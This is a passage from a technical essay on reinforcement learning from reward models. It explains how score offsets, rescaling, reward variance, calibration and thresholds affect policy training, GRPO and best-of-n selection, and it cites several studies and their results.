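where η is the step size and r̄ is the average score. With η = 1, a single step lowers the probability of the middling reply from 33.3% to 30.1% under L and raises it to 36.0% under H. An explanation of the ranking would be the same for both reward models, although they push the chatbot in opposite directions.

GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a popular training algorithm, samples a group of replies, subtracts the group's mean score from each reply's score, and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's scores. The standard deviation is 0.45 for both reward models. Dividing by a positive number can't change a sign, so L still pushes the middling reply down and H still pushes it up.

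Groups of two replies are an exception. Each score differs from the mean by half the gap between the two scores, and the standard deviation is also half the gap, so the results are always +1 and −1. As *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) notes, only the sign of the score difference remains, so this version of GRPO uses only the order of the two replies. With three or more replies, the sizes of the gaps matter again.

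### Where penalised training ends up

These are the effects of a single step. Without a penalty for straying from the starting model, L and H would eventually produce the same chatbot in this example, because once the average score under H rises above 0.9, training pushes the middling reply down there too. With the usual penalty, even the end points differ. The ideal policy is proportional to π_ref · e^(r/β), so for any two replies A and B to the same prompt,

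π*(A) / π*(B) = [π_ref(A) / π_ref(B)] · e^((r(A) − r(B))/β)

As before, a prompt offset cancels. Multiplying every score by a positive constant c multiplies the exponent by c, which makes the chatbot favour high-scoring replies more strongly. A developer can undo this by multiplying β by c, as *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) points out. But no choice of β can undo a change that stretches some gaps between scores and shrinks others. Going from L to H makes the gap between the poor and middling replies nine times as large and shrinks the gap between the middling and good replies to a ninth of its size.

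The table gives the ideal policy for the three replies with β = 1.

| Scores | Change from L | Poor | Middling | Good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0.1, 1 | None | 21% | 23% | 56% |
| 5, 5.1, 6 | Offset | 21% | 23% | 56% |
| 0, 0.2, 2 | Rescaled | 10% | 13% | 77% |
| 0, 0.9, 1 | Bent (model H) | 16% | 40% | 44% |

Some researchers deliberately transform scores. Developers may use a trained chatbot with a further procedure, such as best-of-*n*, and *InfAlign* (2024) shows that the ideal training scores then depend on that procedure, the reward model and the starting chatbot. Transforming scores can also be equivalent to changing the penalty, which is usually the divergence from the new policy to the reference. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) derives a transformation of the reward that, under the usual penalty, gives the same ideal policy as penalizing the divergence in the other direction. The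 transformation preserves the order of the scores but stretches the gaps between high scores.

### Reward variance and the speed of training

Developers rarely train a chatbot until it reaches the ideal policy, so the speed of improvement also matters. Razin, Wang and colleagues relate it to *reward variance*, the variance of the scores of the replies the chatbot currently writes. They prove that the time needed for a given improvement is at least

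t ≥ C · (average reward variance over the training prompts)^(−1/3)

where C depends on the size of the improvement, the length of the replies, the penalty and how sensitive the network's outputs are to its weights. Reducing the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore raises this minimum time tenfold, if C stays the same. The bound applies both to the reward used for training and to the true reward. The proof assumes very small training steps and exact gradients, which real training only approximates.

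The gradient shrinks when the likely replies have nearly equal scores. Bay and Yearick (2026) describe the extreme case in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*. When a checker marks every reply in a group right, or every reply wrong, the scores have zero variance and the chatbot learns nothing from that prompt. Bay and Yearick calculate that this would happen to 44% of groups of eight replies on a collection of about 216,000 mathematics problems.

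A reward model can have perfect accuracy and almost no variance, because accuracy depends on the order of the scores and variance depends on the gaps between them. Razin and colleagues use this to construct two reward models for the same chatbot. One orders every reply correctly but gives almost the same score to all the replies the chatbot is likely to write. The other scores one good reply far above the rest and orders nearly all the others wrongly, so its accuracy can be as low as 2% with 100 possible replies. Training with the accurate model can take arbitrarily long to reach a given improvement. With the inaccurate model, the time is at most proportional to 1 divided by the probability that the chatbot gives the good reply before training.

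This doesn't mean accuracy is harmful. The same paper proves that at almost any level of accuracy, some reward models train a chatbot quickly and others slowly.

The researchers tested the argument on Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, with ArmoRM's scores standing in for the true reward. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of comparisons between Pythia's own replies and comparisons between replies from UltraFeedback. They made a sixth by compressing the gaps between the true rewards without changing their order. The table shows four of the six and the true reward, after the researchers put all the scores on a common scale.

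| Reward used for training | Reward variance | Accuracy on Pythia's replies | Accuracy on UltraFeedback replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on Pythia's replies | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on an equal mixture | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained only on UltraFeedback replies | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True reward with compressed gaps | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

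The chatbot trained on the compressed rewards improved significantly more slowly than those trained on less accurate reward models. For the first couple of passes through the data, training on one of the imperfect reward models raised the true reward faster than training on the true reward did. That advantage disappeared with longer training, because the true reward levelled off sooner under imperfect models and sometimes fell.

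After one pass, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.40 with accuracy averaged over both kinds of replies. The average of variance and accuracy had the strongest correlation, at 0.94. These figures come from only a handful of reward models, and the correlation with accuracy is negative partly because they included a perfectly accurate model with compressed gaps between its scores. That model is still the most useful test of the ranking view. It ranks all replies exactly as the true reward does, so no explanation of its rankings could have revealed why it worked poorly.

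Multiplying all the scores by a constant raises the variance but doesn't solve the problem, because it also amplifies the noise in gradients estimated from a few sampled replies. In preliminary experiments, it didn't change the results. *Accelerating RLHF Training with Reward Variance Increase* (2025) proposes adjusting the rewards in a more elaborate way to speed up training.

### The effect of the starting chatbot

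Reward variance also depends on how often the chatbot writes each reply. When all three replies are equally likely, the variance is 0.20 under both L and H. If the chatbot writes the good reply 1% of the time and each of the others 49.5% of the time, the variance is still 0.20 under H but only 0.01 under L. The average score under L falls to 0.06, so training on L now makes the middling reply more likely, even though L's scores haven't changed.

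Razin and colleagues proved that one reward model can be much better for some starting policies and another much better for others. They also trained several Pythia and Llama chatbots with four public reward models, and the best reward model varied by chatbot. One reward model had the highest variance for every chatbot and produced the largest gains in its own score. But it was inaccurate, so the true reward didn't rise correspondingly.

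*Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) notes that penalised training only reweights replies the starting chatbot could already write. If the starting chatbot gives a reply zero probability, a high score can't change that. An explanation of how a reward model will change a chatbot therefore has to specify the starting chatbot, while an explanation of the scores or their order doesn't.

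### When a high variance isn't enough

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same group, shows that variance at the start of training can be misleading. The problem arises when the chatbot writes a mediocre reply much more often than the best one. Suppose the true rewards are 1 for the best reply, 0.8 for the mediocre one and −1 for bad ones, and the chatbot writes them 1%, 60% and 39% of the time. The average reward is 0.10. By the formula for a training step, the logit of the best reply rises by 0.01 × 0.90 = 0.009 and that of the mediocre reply by 0.60 × 0.70 = 0.42. The chatbot ends up writing the mediocre reply almost every time, which leaves little variance to learn from.

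Suppose the reward model wrongly scores the mediocre reply at −1. The average falls to −0.98, so the best reply's logit rises by 0.020 and the mediocre reply's falls by 0.012. The error reduces the initial variance from 0.77 to 0.04, but it steers the chatbot directly towards the best reply. Shang and colleagues prove that the time saved can be arbitrarily large if the best reply is rare enough at the start. The proof covers a simplified policy that treats the replies as unrelated. If the mediocre and best replies are similar, rewarding one can help the chatbot learn the other.

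The researchers found a similar effect when they trained a small Qwen model to satisfy two instructions at once. If one instruction was much easier than the other, giving half a point for each could lead the model to learn only the easy one, while rewarding only replies that satisfied both could lead it to learn both. But when a model almost never satisfies every requirement, partial credit may be the only way for it to start learning.

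Across 13 reward models and four language models, they also found that ranking accuracy poorly predicted how much training increased the true reward. They then stopped counting a ranking error if the worse replies still scored below the chatbot's average, since training wouldn't make those replies more likely. This typically improved the correlation, but it stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. Some of the weakness may come from the test examples rather than accuracy itself, because accuracy on a standard benchmark predicted the results even less well than accuracy on examples from the training prompts.

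### Two verifiers that choose equally well

*SWE-RM* (Shum, Hui and colleagues, 2025) compared two verifiers that score a coding agent's attempts to fix software problems. When the verifiers chose the best of several attempts, they raised the success rate by nearly the same amount, 4.7 and 4.5 percentage points. But when the researchers used the scores as rewards, the agent trained on one verifier improved smoothly, while training on the other became unstable and collapsed.

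The verifier that worked better for training had an AUC 0.095 higher. AUC is the chance that a successful attempt scores above a failed one. That verifier was also three times better *calibrated*, meaning its scores were closer to the real success rates. For example, a verifier is badly calibrated at a score of 0.9 if only 60% of the attempts with that score succeed.

Shum and colleagues conclude that both properties matter for training, but the comparison can't separate their effects because the verifiers differed in both. AUC also depends only on order, so some of the difference may come from how the verifiers ranked attempts below the top one, which best-of-*n* ignores. In later experiments, they trained agents with GSPO, a relative of GRPO that compares attempts at the same task. An error that shifts every score for a task equally cancels out in such training, so calibration in general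 may matter less than the gaps between attempts' scores.

### What score differences keep

None of these results requires going back to the raw score. The ranking view can retreat from ranks to score differences for the same prompt, which keep the gaps and discard the offset. The ideal policy depends on the scores only through r(A) − r(B). Reward variance is also half the average squared difference between the scores of two replies drawn at random:

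Var = ½ · average of [r(y) − r(y′)]²

For policy training, the most useful difference to explain is between a reply's score and the average score of the chatbot's replies to that prompt. For the middling reply, this difference is −0.27 under L and +0.27 under H, so explaining it would show a disagreement between L and H that the ranks don't show.

This is a strong reply, but it depends on whether the training data determine the gaps between scores. If the labellers' comparisons are perfectly consistent, they determine only the order. An explanation of the gaps then still accurately describes what will drive the chatbot's training, but not anything the labellers expressed.

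Score differences also can't explain whether a score passes a threshold. Scores of 0.9 and 0.7 differ by 0.2, as do scores of 0.4 and 0.2, but a filter with a threshold of 0.5 accepts both solutions in the first pair and neither in the second. In *Beyond Solver Verdicts* (2026), a reward model that scored individual steps ranked translations of problems into formal logic reasonably well, but at a threshold of 0.5 it flagged only 15.8% of the faulty ones.

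A threshold that works on one kind of question may fail on another. *Certified by Abstention* (2026) set thresholds on school mathematics problems and applied them to other subjects. For one Qwen model, it aimed for at most 16% of accepted answers to be wrong. With a probe as the scorer, 6% of accepted answers were wrong on a set of science questions, but 29% were wrong on StrategyQA, whose questions need several steps of reasoning. On StrategyQA, 33% of all the model's answers were wrong, so the probe had barely separated right answers from wrong ones. Moving the threshold might not have been enough to meet the target.

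The differences between a calibrated verifier's scores can leave out the most important information. A hard question may lower each solution's chance of being correct from 0.9 to 0.5. All the scores then fall equally, so their differences don't show the drop, but a user deciding whether to trust an answer needs to know about it. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) argues that calibration makes rewards comparable across prompts. About 80% of responses that score 0.8 should be correct, whichever prompt they answer.

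Comparable scores also matter when rejection sampling keeps the best replies from a pool covering many prompts. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski show that a prompt offset changes how many replies the developer keeps for each prompt, which alone can lower the quality of the selection.

In policy training, the relative size of the score gaps on different prompts matters, though offsets still don't, because the chatbot doesn't choose its prompts. Suppose a change to the chatbot makes the better reply 10 percentage points more likely on a cookery prompt and 10 points less likely on a medical one. The change raises the average reward if the better reply leads by 3 reward points in cookery and 1 in medicine, but lowers it if the leads are 1 and 3, even though the order of the replies is the same in both cases. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) proves that, because of such trade-offs, no method that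 learns only from rankings can always find the best achievable model. *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion, but adds that even modest information about the size of preferences can greatly reduce the loss.

The training algorithm also affects how much each prompt counts. Bay and Yearick prove that, with right-or-wrong marks, the size of a GRPO update is proportional to the standard deviation of the marks, σ. Without GRPO's division by σ, it would be proportional to σ². In a group of eight answers, σ is 0.33 when one is correct and 0.50 when half are. The harder prompt therefore gets 66% as much weight as the other with the division and 44% without it. On their collection of mathematics problems, the division raised the share of the training signal from very easy and very hard problems from 13.9% to 24.7%. An explanation of one score difference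 can't reveal this weighting, because the weighting depends on the rest of the group.

The table matches each use of a score to the quantity an explanation should account for.

| Use of the score | Changes that make no difference | Quantity to explain |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the best of *n* replies | Any change that preserves the order | Which candidate ranks first |
| Training a policy with a penalty | A prompt offset, or rescaling all scores and β together | The reply's score minus the average for the chatbot's replies to that prompt |
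| Training with GRPO, three or more replies per group | A prompt offset or a positive rescaling for each prompt | The same difference divided by the group's standard deviation |
| Training with GRPO, two replies per group | Any change that preserves the order | Which of the two replies scores higher |
| Accepting or rejecting at a fixed threshold | Any change that leaves each score on the same side | Whether the score passes, and by how much |
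| Reading a verifier's score as a probability | None | The score itself |
| Choosing among replies to different prompts | Any change that preserves the order of the whole pool | The score difference between replies to different prompts |
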